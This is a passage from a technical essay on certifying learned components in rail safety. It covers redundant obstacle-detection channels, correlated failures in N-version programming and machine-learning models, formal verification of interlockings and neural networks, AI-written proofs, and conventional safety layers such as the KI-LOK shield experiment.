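Simulation can make track tests more efficient by showing which conditions are dangerous. In the example with slippery rails, engineers could spray a test track with detergent and run the controller there. About 300 independent stops without an overrun would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure probability in those conditions. If such rails occur in only one approach in 100,000, then by that bound they contribute at most 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure probability. As with any stratified test, the engineers would still need evidence for how often slippery rails occur and for the failure rate on ordinary rails.

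## Can redundant learned channels reach the target together?

Simulation does not remove the need for millions of real approaches, but combining several detectors with higher miss rates might. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. A few hundred trials are enough to check each detector's rate. The calculation fails if the detectors tend to miss the same obstacles.

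### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues developed their coupon-collector test as one step in the risk assessment of a driverless freight train that detects obstacles with cameras. They set the tolerable hazard rate (THR) for missed obstacles at 10⁻⁷ per hour, reasoning that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They limit the train to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

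The train has three detection modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. They have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear. So the train fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

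Letting any channel stop the train causes more needless stops, because a single false alarm is enough. If each channel raised one false alarm a week, all at different times, the train would stop needlessly almost once a day.

### The Markov model

Gleirscher and colleagues use a Markov model, a set of states and the rates of moving between them, to find out how often a module misses an obstacle. The model follows one processing cycle, which starts when the environment supplies either an obstacle or a degraded image, such as one taken in dense fog. Each channel then senses the input, interprets it and passes its result to a voter, which combines the two results. A fault can occur at any stage with a set probability. A program adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in a missed obstacle or an undetected degraded image without an error flag.

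The miss probabilities of the two channels stay in the result as variables, so engineers can insert better figures later. Faults in the sensors, wiring and voter turn out to matter very little. The module's miss probability is close to the product of the two channels' probabilities, and for channels that each miss 4% of obstacles it is

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

The study assumes two events a day, counting both obstacles and degraded images. If the three modules fail independently, the hazard rate is

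(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times below the target.

The preprint also gives a single-module rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give (2/24) × 0.0016, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Peleska and colleagues use the higher figure in their later report on the same design. The lower figure might come from a version of the model in which half of the events are degraded images and the module detects all of those images. That would halve the module's miss probability and divide the three-module rate by eight, so the conclusion would not change.

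### How much accuracy matters

The 4% is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues cite reports that neither networks nor conventional image processing had achieved a miss rate below 2% by 2023. The table shows how the hazard rate per hour depends on the assumed figure if all the channels fail independently.

| Missed by each channel | One module | Two modules | Three modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² |
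| 4% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Three modules would meet the target even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles. More accurate networks would therefore add little to the safety argument for three modules, but they would allow a simpler design, since two modules would be enough if every channel missed 2%.

Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels could also allow a two-out-of-three vote, which would reduce needless stops. The train would then continue if two channels reported a clear track, so two simultaneous misses would be enough to cause the hazard. With a 4% miss rate per channel, the hazard rate would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the target, each channel's miss rate could be at most 2.5%.

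### How much the modules may share

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several channels fail together. Suppose a share β of each module's misses has causes that make all three modules miss at once, while the rest are independent. The hazard rate becomes

(2/24) × [β × 0.0016 + ((1 − β) × 0.0016)³]

The second term is tiny, so the rate depends almost entirely on the first. The rate reaches the target of 10⁻⁷ when β is about 0.075%, meaning one miss in 1,340 is shared. If 1% of a module's misses are shared, the rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 13 times the target.

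For example, one obstacle in 100,000 might be a grey tarpaulin lying on grey ballast in drizzle, which none of the channels can distinguish from the track. Such obstacles alone would cause hazards at a rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Making the channels better at detecting everything else would not lower this rate.

Dependence inside a module does much less harm. If the three modules were independent, the second channel in each could miss up to 27% of the obstacles the first missed, instead of 4%, and the train would still meet the target. Making the modules differ from each other therefore matters more than making the two channels within each module differ. But the design uses the same pair of methods in every module. Gleirscher and colleagues require differently trained networks and different image-processing software in each, which may not be enough.

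### Why independent development does not give independent errors

Channels can fail together even if their developers never communicate and no fault is common to them all. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) explains that some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so separately built channels tend to fail on the same inputs.

Suppose nine obstacles in ten are easy, and each channel misses 1% of them. The tenth is hard, and each channel misses 31% of those. The average is still 4%. Even if the six channels fail independently within each group, all six miss an obstacle with probability

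0.9 × 0.01⁶ + 0.1 × 0.31⁶ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is more than 20,000 times the figure for full independence and gives a hazard rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the target.

Bad weather and bad light are the obvious hard conditions, because all the cameras face the same way at the same moment. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both channels of a module, but expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. This seems reasonable for dense fog, but in light mist or low sun most shapes remain visible, so a channel may miss a person in the glare without reporting a fault.

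Littlewood and colleagues report that research has found no simple upper limit on the correlation between two channels, so the assessor must evaluate the pair as a whole. They examine how much it helps to record each channel's failures separately. In one example, the assessor knows that channel A fails on average once in 1,000 demands and channel B once in 2,000, and initially considers every possible rate of joint failure equally likely. In 10,000 demands, A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, and they never fail together. The assessor can then be 95% sure that the joint failure probability is at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Without the separate records, knowing only that the two never failed together, the limit would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Both limits are hundreds of times higher than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that independence would imply.

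A test without any failures can even raise the 95% limit slightly. If neither channel fails in those 10,000 demands, the limit rises to 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. Given the known failure rates, the assessor expected about 15 failures if the channels fail separately, but about 10 if B fails only when A does, so seeing none makes the second possibility more likely.

### The test on pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that their result requires independence and propose a statistical test for it. Both channels process the same images, and an existing algorithm identifies the pixels in each image that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the pixels used by one channel are statistically related to those used by the other. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses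 are independent and multiply the probabilities.

Two channels that use different pixels can still miss the same obstacle, because a miss also depends on what is in the image. One channel might rely on the edges of the rails and the other on the texture of the ballast, and both might overlook the same grey tarpaulin.

The test could also reject a good pair. Two channels that correctly detect a person on the track should both rely on the pixels that show the person. The pixels they rely on will then be related because both channels work.

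A chi-squared test is also hard to apply to images. It compares how often each combination of results occurs with how often it would occur under independence, and it requires several expected cases of each combination. An image with a million pixels has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible sets of essential pixels, so engineers would have to reduce each set to a few categories and could lose the relationship they were looking for. Even a well-designed test that finds no relationship shows only that any relationship was too weak to detect with that sample. For the freight train, engineers need evidence that shared causes account for less than one miss in 1,340.

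The method could still help developers find channels that work too similarly. It does not seem able to justify multiplying their miss probabilities.

### Separately written programs

The best-known experiment on independence concerns conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

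The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.0007. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The discrepancy grows with the number of programs that fail together, and the cases in which three or more fail at once are more worrying for a design with six channels. The published failure rates imply less than one expected case of this kind, but the experiment produced 704.

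Many pairs of programs never failed together, but one program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed in all of those cases. Running the two side by side would have gained nothing over the Virginia program alone. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

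Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from a single application and does not mean that redundancy is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, giving the same specification to 69 combinations of AI coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests produced 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using three programs with a majority vote still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

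That average combines two kinds of group. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a typical single program. A railway that picked three programs would not know which kind of group it had until it tested them together. Using a different programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code counts about 425 coincident failures each for the Pascal, Python and Rust programs.

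Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors in their experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, while Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused theirs. For learned channels, the training images and their labels take the place of a specification, so networks trained on the same images could likewise share gaps.

### Why experiments cannot confirm independence

These experiments could refute independence because the programs failed together often enough to be counted. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can confirm independence for very reliable systems.

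They consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second, with a majority vote. If failures are independent, the system's failure probability in an hour is

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

Testing might not reveal the difference. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence implies a joint failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, there is a 92% chance that a 100-year test would produce no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the programs are independent and underestimate the joint failure rate a thousandfold.

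Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but cannot confirm one at these rates. This applies directly to the freight train, whose individual channels miss often enough for their rates to be easy to measure, but whose safety claim depends on the channels missing together, which should almost never happen.

### Shared errors between networks

Machine-learning models also make correlated errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a paper from the insurance industry, found them throughout its simulations with real data. The joint risk was especially large when models shared algorithms, training data or a pretrained model. Railway suppliers are likely to share all three, since publicly available images of obstacles on tracks are scarce.

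*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) provides more detailed measurements from language models. It compared pairs of models that judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The errors were positively correlated in all 498 comparisons with one type of probe and in 89% with another. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the shared errors. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate probe in each pair. The freight-train calculation assumes that the second channel in a module exposes 96% of the first one's misses.

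The models' own answers had an average error correlation of 0.25. At that correlation, two channels that each miss 4% would miss together in 1.1% of cases, about seven times the 0.16% in the Markov model. If the modules were still independent, the train would fall just short of its target. The 0.075% limit on shared misses between modules corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.00075.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The train uses a safer rule than a majority vote. It stops if any channel detects the obstacle, so it fails only if every channel misses it. The more relevant figure is therefore that all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only 0.003% of the questions, even if each model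 were wrong half the time.

Using more capable models may not make redundant channels fail more independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. This may be because the easy, idiosyncratic errors disappear first.

None of these language-model studies measured how often a camera network and a conventional image-processing program miss the same obstacle. These two may share fewer errors than two networks would, because only one of them learns from training images. Adding radar or laser sensors, as Gleirscher and colleagues suggest, should help more, since glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But a low, flat obstacle may be hard for every sensor to detect. The evidence makes it implausible to assume, without measurement,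 that the channels fail independently, but it does not provide a correlation to use instead.

### Counting joint misses

Engineers can measure dependence directly by running all the channels on the same obstacles. Within a module, the first channel should miss about 400 of 10,000 obstacles. If the channels fail independently, the second should miss about 16 of those 400, while the limit of 27% would allow 106. A test of this size could easily distinguish these two cases.

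Showing that the modules rarely miss together is much harder. To meet the target, all three may miss together on at most one event in 830,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 2.5 million independent events without a joint miss. At two events per train per day, 100 trains would need 34 years. Testers could place obstacles on a test track instead of waiting for them, but they would need a realistic mixture of objects, weather and light. Peleska and colleagues plan to use 450,000 independent obstacle images for a single network. If testers ran the three modules on that many images and all three never missed the same obstacle, the 95% upper bound on the rate of joint misses would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still more than five times the target.

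Two signal readers that each miss one stop signal in 3,160 would together meet the limit of one in ten million if their misses were independent. The fleet could test each reader to the 1-in-3,160 rate in five days, whereas testing a single reader to the full limit would take 41 years. But if low sun makes both readers miss the signal on one approach in a million, their joint miss rate is ten times the limit. Testing to rule out all such shared causes would again take 30 million approaches. A second safeguard that does not depend on seeing the signal, such as a conventional safety layer, would avoid this cause.

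### What EN 50129 allows

Under EN 50129, redundancy counts only against random hardware faults, not against systematic failures such as a network's missed detections. Even convincing evidence that the learned channels are independent would therefore not earn credit for redundancy against those missed detections.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider it acceptable to neglect design faults in hardware and conventional software developed to SIL 4, but not the errors left after training. They therefore conclude that the current railway standards are not enough to certify the obstacle detector. They propose assessing it under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets assessors account for such errors. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers hazards arising when a function performs inadequately even though no component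 has failed. The rest of the train's control system would still follow the railway standards.

This addresses the certification route more than the arithmetic. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical requirements tied to SILs. The target therefore still has to come from elsewhere, and the supplier still has to justify multiplying the miss probabilities. They also use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the system need not detect simultaneous faults in all three modules, because each module's failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That argument seems sound for three circuit boards that wear out separately, but not for three networks that may have learned to fail on the same inputs.

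## Can a proof replace some of the testing?

Each test of a learned component covers a single input, so showing that the component meets a strict limit on its failure rate takes millions of tests. A proof can cover a whole set of inputs, including ones nobody has tried, but it requires an exact statement of what the system must never do. Engineers can write such a statement for an interlocking and for some small networks, but not for a network that detects stop signals in camera images.

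### Why interlocking logic suits proof

An interlocking repeatedly reads the state of the track equipment, computes a response and sends commands. Its program has a finite number of states, and signalling engineers have written rules that exclude the unsafe ones. One rule is that points may move only when every track section over them is clear.

In model checking, a program searches all the states that the interlocking can reach for one that breaks a rule. This is difficult because a typical British interlocking has around 2 to the power of 2,000 states, according to *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). If the search is too large, engineers can run a sample of simulations, as in *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016). This gives a statistical bound with a chosen confidence, not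 a proof.

Iliasov and colleagues avoid the search by using induction. Their tool, SafeCap, checks that each rule holds when the interlocking starts up. It then assumes the rule holds in some state and tries to prove it still holds after each possible update. If both steps succeed, the rule holds in every state the interlocking can reach. About 50 rules and 10,000 updates give half a million small questions, which a computer can answer one by one. The longest of three recent runs covered 55 rules and 112,560 updates, or 6.2 million questions, in 265 seconds.

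Iliasov and colleagues have used SafeCap to check 26 British interlockings. In trials on six of them, it consistently found known errors, some of them planted, in minutes, where manual checks would take weeks. It also raises false alarms, because it fails to prove up to one in 10,000 true statements. This takes up engineers' time but does not hide an error.

Iliasov and colleagues prove compliance with signalling principles, and rely on long experience and expert review for the claim that those principles are safe enough. They consider a proof that trains never collide almost hopeless, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and some trains have to share a platform or couple together. In 2021 the tool only supplemented manual checking and testing, and its developers were still preparing the safety case for replacing some of that work.

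### The B method on the Paris metro

SafeCap checks a finished program, whereas with the B method engineers build the proof while they write the software. They start with a mathematical specification, which might include a rule that doors open only when the train is standing at a platform. They add detail in steps until the specification translates directly into code, and at each step they prove that the new version still satisfies the previous one.

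The first major use was the automatic pilot of Paris metro line 14, which has run without drivers since October 1998. Its developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B models and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada code. They proved that the safety software met its specification, and afterwards no bugs turned up in testing or service. At the defect rates that Ladkin gives for Praxis, a program of that length would contain 3 to 19 defects. The comparison is rough, because the software may still contain defects that nobody has found.

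In the early 2000s only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used the B method (Bonvoisin, *25 years of formal methods at RATP*, 2016). European procurement rules required open competition, so RATP, which runs the Paris metro, also turned to proofs of software that suppliers had already written by other methods. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* describes such a proof for a Thales interlocking.

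### How a verifier covers every input

A trained network is a fixed program, so engineers can try to prove statements about it. They specify a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. A program called a verifier then proves that the condition holds, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

Most of the networks in question use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two units:

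a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output = a + b

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Bound propagation calculates the range of each unit in turn. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove the condition. The verifier therefore splits the region at zero. If x is positive, b is zero, and if x is negative, a is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so two short calculations prove the condition for infinitely many inputs.

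Larger networks need more splits. A network with 300 units, each of which either passes its number on or outputs zero, could have 2^300 cases. Verifiers are practical only because good bounds let them settle most of these cases together.

### The aircraft collision networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

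Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these were independent and none had failed, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove ten properties of the networks instead. The table shows some of their results.

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time for settled cases |
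|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proof for all | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
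| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |

The violation was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to remove the disagreement by retraining. Reluplex did not prove that aircraft following the advice would miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move.

A learned braking controller could suit this approach equally well. If it receives the train's speed, load, gradient and distance to the stopping point as numbers, engineers can write down when it must brake and use a verifier to check whether it does so for every combination of inputs within stated ranges. The proof would cover the command to brake, but not whether the train stops on slippery rails.

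### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three of these 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes for each question. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

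| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Violations | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with generated images | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

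These success rates are not typical, because the organisers of some sets removed easy questions. The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller than VGGNet-16, but in most cases a slight change to the picture could change their output, so the property being checked was false and even a faster verifier could not have proved it.

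Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner returned only one. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network in use. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee that its proofs were sound.

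Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, recommend that model checkers produce a certificate with each proof, which a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar requirement for network verifiers as a long-term goal. Until then, an assessor has to trust a large, complicated tool, and any doubt about the tool has the same effect as doubt about whether a program is perfect in a Bayesian analysis.

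### Combining a proof with tests

A proof that covers only some of the inputs can still reduce the number of tests. If the component cannot fail inside the proved region, then

failure probability ≤ share of inputs outside the region × failure rate outside it

Suppose a braking controller is allowed at most 10⁻⁷ failures per approach, and a proof rules out failures on all but one approach in a thousand. To meet the limit, the controller must fail on at most one in 10,000 of the remaining approaches. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule then requires 30,000 failure-free tests drawn from those approaches, instead of 30 million from all approaches.

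| Share outside the proof | Failure-free tests needed from the remainder |
|---|---|
| All (no proof) | 30 million |
| 1 in 10 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 |

The railway also needs evidence that at most one in a thousand approaches falls outside the region. If 660 of the 730,000 approaches in the fleet's one-year log fall outside it, the 97.5% upper limit on the share is just under one in a thousand, provided the approaches are independent. The tests must then also reach 97.5% confidence so that the two chances of error add up to 5%, which raises the number of tests from 30,000 to about 37,000. If the railway later runs heavier trains and the share rises to one in a hundred, the bound rises to 10⁻⁶.

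The proof shortens testing only if the cases it doesn't cover can be produced on purpose. In normal service, the fleet makes only about 730 such approaches a year, so collecting 30,000 would take 41 years, as long as collecting 30 million approaches of all kinds. For a controller that receives four numbers, a computer can generate them in minutes. But their mix must still match the mix in service, and the cases outside the proof are likely to be the unusual ones, for which the railway has the least data.

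### No formula for a red signal

Engineers have no definition of a stop signal in terms of pixels, so they cannot state what a proof about the signal reader should show. Most proofs about image networks instead start from one picture with a known answer and show that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes slightly.

Such regions are tiny compared with the differences between two approaches to a signal. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A train at 100 km/h covers that in less than a millionth of a second. Proofs for the regions around 10,000 recorded approaches would therefore cover almost no later approaches, and the number of tests would still be 30 million.

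Even these limited proofs often fail. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained to resist small changes to photographs. It classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test pictures that the correct answer would survive a change of up to 2 in 255 brightness levels. For a new picture in service, the verifier could prove that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

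For the taxiing network in the table, a second network generates camera images from four numbers, so the verifier has to cover only those numbers instead of every pixel. Two of them describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent variations in the surroundings. Engineers could build a similar generator for stop signals, with numbers for distance, sun and dirt on the lens. But a proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. To use the proof in the combined bound, engineers would have to show what fraction of real approaches those images represent, and it is hard to see how they could do that to within one in a thousand.

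Proofs about numbers also depend on the equipment that supplies those numbers. The ACAS Xu results do not cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance. Iliasov and colleagues likewise require that the trackside equipment match the plans and that the interlocking's inputs and outputs be wired correctly. A railway still has to check these conditions on site.

### AI-written proofs

For conventional software, the main obstacle to proof has been the expert time it takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

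The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system.

The proofs in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per test program. Nobody could review that much by hand, but Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that a small, verified checking program rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI makes mistakes along the way. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they need. For example, proving that the program does not crash is much weaker than proving that the signal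 never clears over unlocked points.

Railways could benefit considerably from cheaper proofs because they already have written rules for interlockings and train protection. More suppliers might then prove their software correct, as the developers of line 14 did. Proofs could also cover the conventional code around a learned component, including the code that multiplies its weights. If that code is correct, the computer calculates exactly what the trained weights specify, but those weights can still cause the controller to miss a stop signal.

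AI can speed up the verification of networks as well. Two researchers used Claude to write a new verifier, vibecheck, in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, and the winner settled 3,164. But neither tool could prove any property of the traffic-sign networks, even though those properties concerned only small changes to images that people had already labelled.

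## Can a conventional safety layer carry most of the target?

A railway can let a learned component drive and leave the final decision on braking to conventional code that stops the train at the end of its movement authority. Engineers can prove properties of this code, but nobody can prove that the signal reader recognises every stop signal. The learned component then has to meet only a much looser failure-rate limit, which a short test can support. This works only if the conventional code stops the train in nearly all the cases where the learned component is wrong.

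### Operation and protection

Train control already has this structure. Automatic train operation drives the train within the limits that train protection enforces. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a supervision system above both that regulates the traffic as a whole.

Peleska and colleagues cite work by Flammini and colleagues that calls for strictly separating operation from protection. Protection needs SIL 4, while operation can have a lower SIL because protection keeps the train safe if operation malfunctions. If a learned controller accelerates towards a stop signal, the protection system should brake the train hard, causing a delay.

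### Dividing the limit

Until now the signal reader has had to meet its limit of one miss in ten million alone. Suppose the limit instead applies to trains that run past a stop signal because the reader missed it and the safety layer failed to stop the train:

hazard rate per hour = stop signals per hour × P(reader misses) × P(layer fails, given that the reader missed)

If the layer fails at most once in 10,000 demands, independently of the reader, the reader can miss up to one stop signal in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, 2,995 approaches without a miss support that rate at 95% confidence. The table shows other ways to divide the overall limit between the layer and the reader, and repeats the calculation for the European design target for catastrophic accidents, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

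| Layer fails on | Reader may miss, for 10⁻⁷ | Fleet test | Reader may miss, for 10⁻⁹ | Fleet test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every demand (no layer) | 1 in 10 million | 41 years | 1 in a billion | 4,100 years |
| 1 demand in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 150 days | 1 in 10 million | 41 years |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 days | 1 in a million | 4 years |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 days | 1 in 100,000 | 150 days |

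A test of a day and a half would cover only one kind of weather, so the railway should spread the approaches over a year or seek out different conditions. The short test also makes retraining practical, because testing a new version of the reader takes another 3,000 approaches with the layer, rather than another 41 years without it.

These figures treat the layer's failure probability as known. If only a bound on it is known, that bound and the reader's each need 97.5% confidence, as with a partial proof, and the reader's test grows to about 3,700 approaches.

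### Separate information

The safety layer must not depend on the camera. In ETCS, the movement authority comes from trackside equipment, so low sun that hides a signal from the camera does not affect the authority. A second program that looked for red lamps in the same images would give much less protection.

Separate equipment can still fail in the same conditions. Suppose the reader misses one stop signal in 1,000 overall, and half of these misses occur in snow. The layer always brakes on time, but in snow one train in 1,000 slides past the signal on slippery rails. If snow accounts for 1% of approaches and the layer never fails otherwise, it fails on one approach in 100,000 overall, ten times better than required. But the combined rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the limit, because the reader's misses are concentrated in the conditions where braking is least effective.

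Engineers can guard against this by requiring both figures to be met in each listed condition as well as on average. This does not protect against an unlisted shared cause. For example, the reader's map and the layer's data might both come from a plan of the line that omits a temporary signal. Such causes may account for at most one in 10,000 of the reader's misses.

### Enough distance to brake

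The layer must also act early enough. A train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 635 metres to stop if its brakes take three seconds to respond and it then decelerates at 0.7 m/s². ETCS calculates this distance continuously and brakes before the signal. A simpler system that reacts only when the train passes the signal needs the same 635 metres of clear track beyond it. With 200 metres, it protects only trains travelling at up to about 53 km/h.

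This limits where the signal reader is useful. On a line with full ETCS, the train receives its movement authority electronically and hardly needs a camera to read signals. The reader would be more useful on lines with lineside signals and older protection, where the layer is weaker. If one in 100 approaches is to an unprotected signal, the reader may miss at most one in 100,000 of those signals, even if the layer never fails at the others.

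### Evidence for the layer's own figure

A SIL 4 layer has at most about 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. If such a failure stays hidden until a yearly check, the layer is out of action for half a year on average, and the probability that it is out of action when needed is

½ × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁵

This is within the limit of one in 10,000, but it leaves out faults in the layer's program and data and assumes that the layer is switched on. Each train runs 7,300 hours a year, so 44 minutes a year with protection switched off would use up the whole allowance.

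Service experience cannot quickly show that the safety layer is reliable enough. If the signal reader misses one signal in 1,000, the fleet places two demands a day on the layer, and 30,000 failure-free demands would take 41 years. Engineers can create more demands by driving test trains towards stop signals without braking, and they can simulate many more. But most of the confidence has to come from conventional development methods and from proof. That seems reasonable for a program that compares a speed and a position with stated limits, although the critics' doubts about inferring failure rates from a SIL apply here too.

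The reader's errors also affect how an assessor classifies the layer. Each train would place a demand on it about seven times a year, which is too often for a low-demand function under IEC 61508, so the layer would need a target failure rate per hour.

### The KI-LOK experiment

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of safeguard around a real network. The network detected signals for a simulated train that had to cross a small shunting yard. The work is part of KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI in trains.

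The first safeguard was a shield, which was part of a model in the B method. The shield contained a map of the signals and ignored any detection where the map showed none. If the network detected nothing where the map showed a signal, the shield stopped the train. The second safeguard was a certificate checker, a conventional program that examined the part of the image where the network had found a signal. If it could not find expected features such as the right contours, it rejected the detection.

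At each step the simulation randomly picked a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signal. It then moved the train with a probability of 75%, and otherwise changed something in the yard, such as a signal. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further. The simulation ran 500 times for each configuration.

| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance travelled |
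|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Yes, except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
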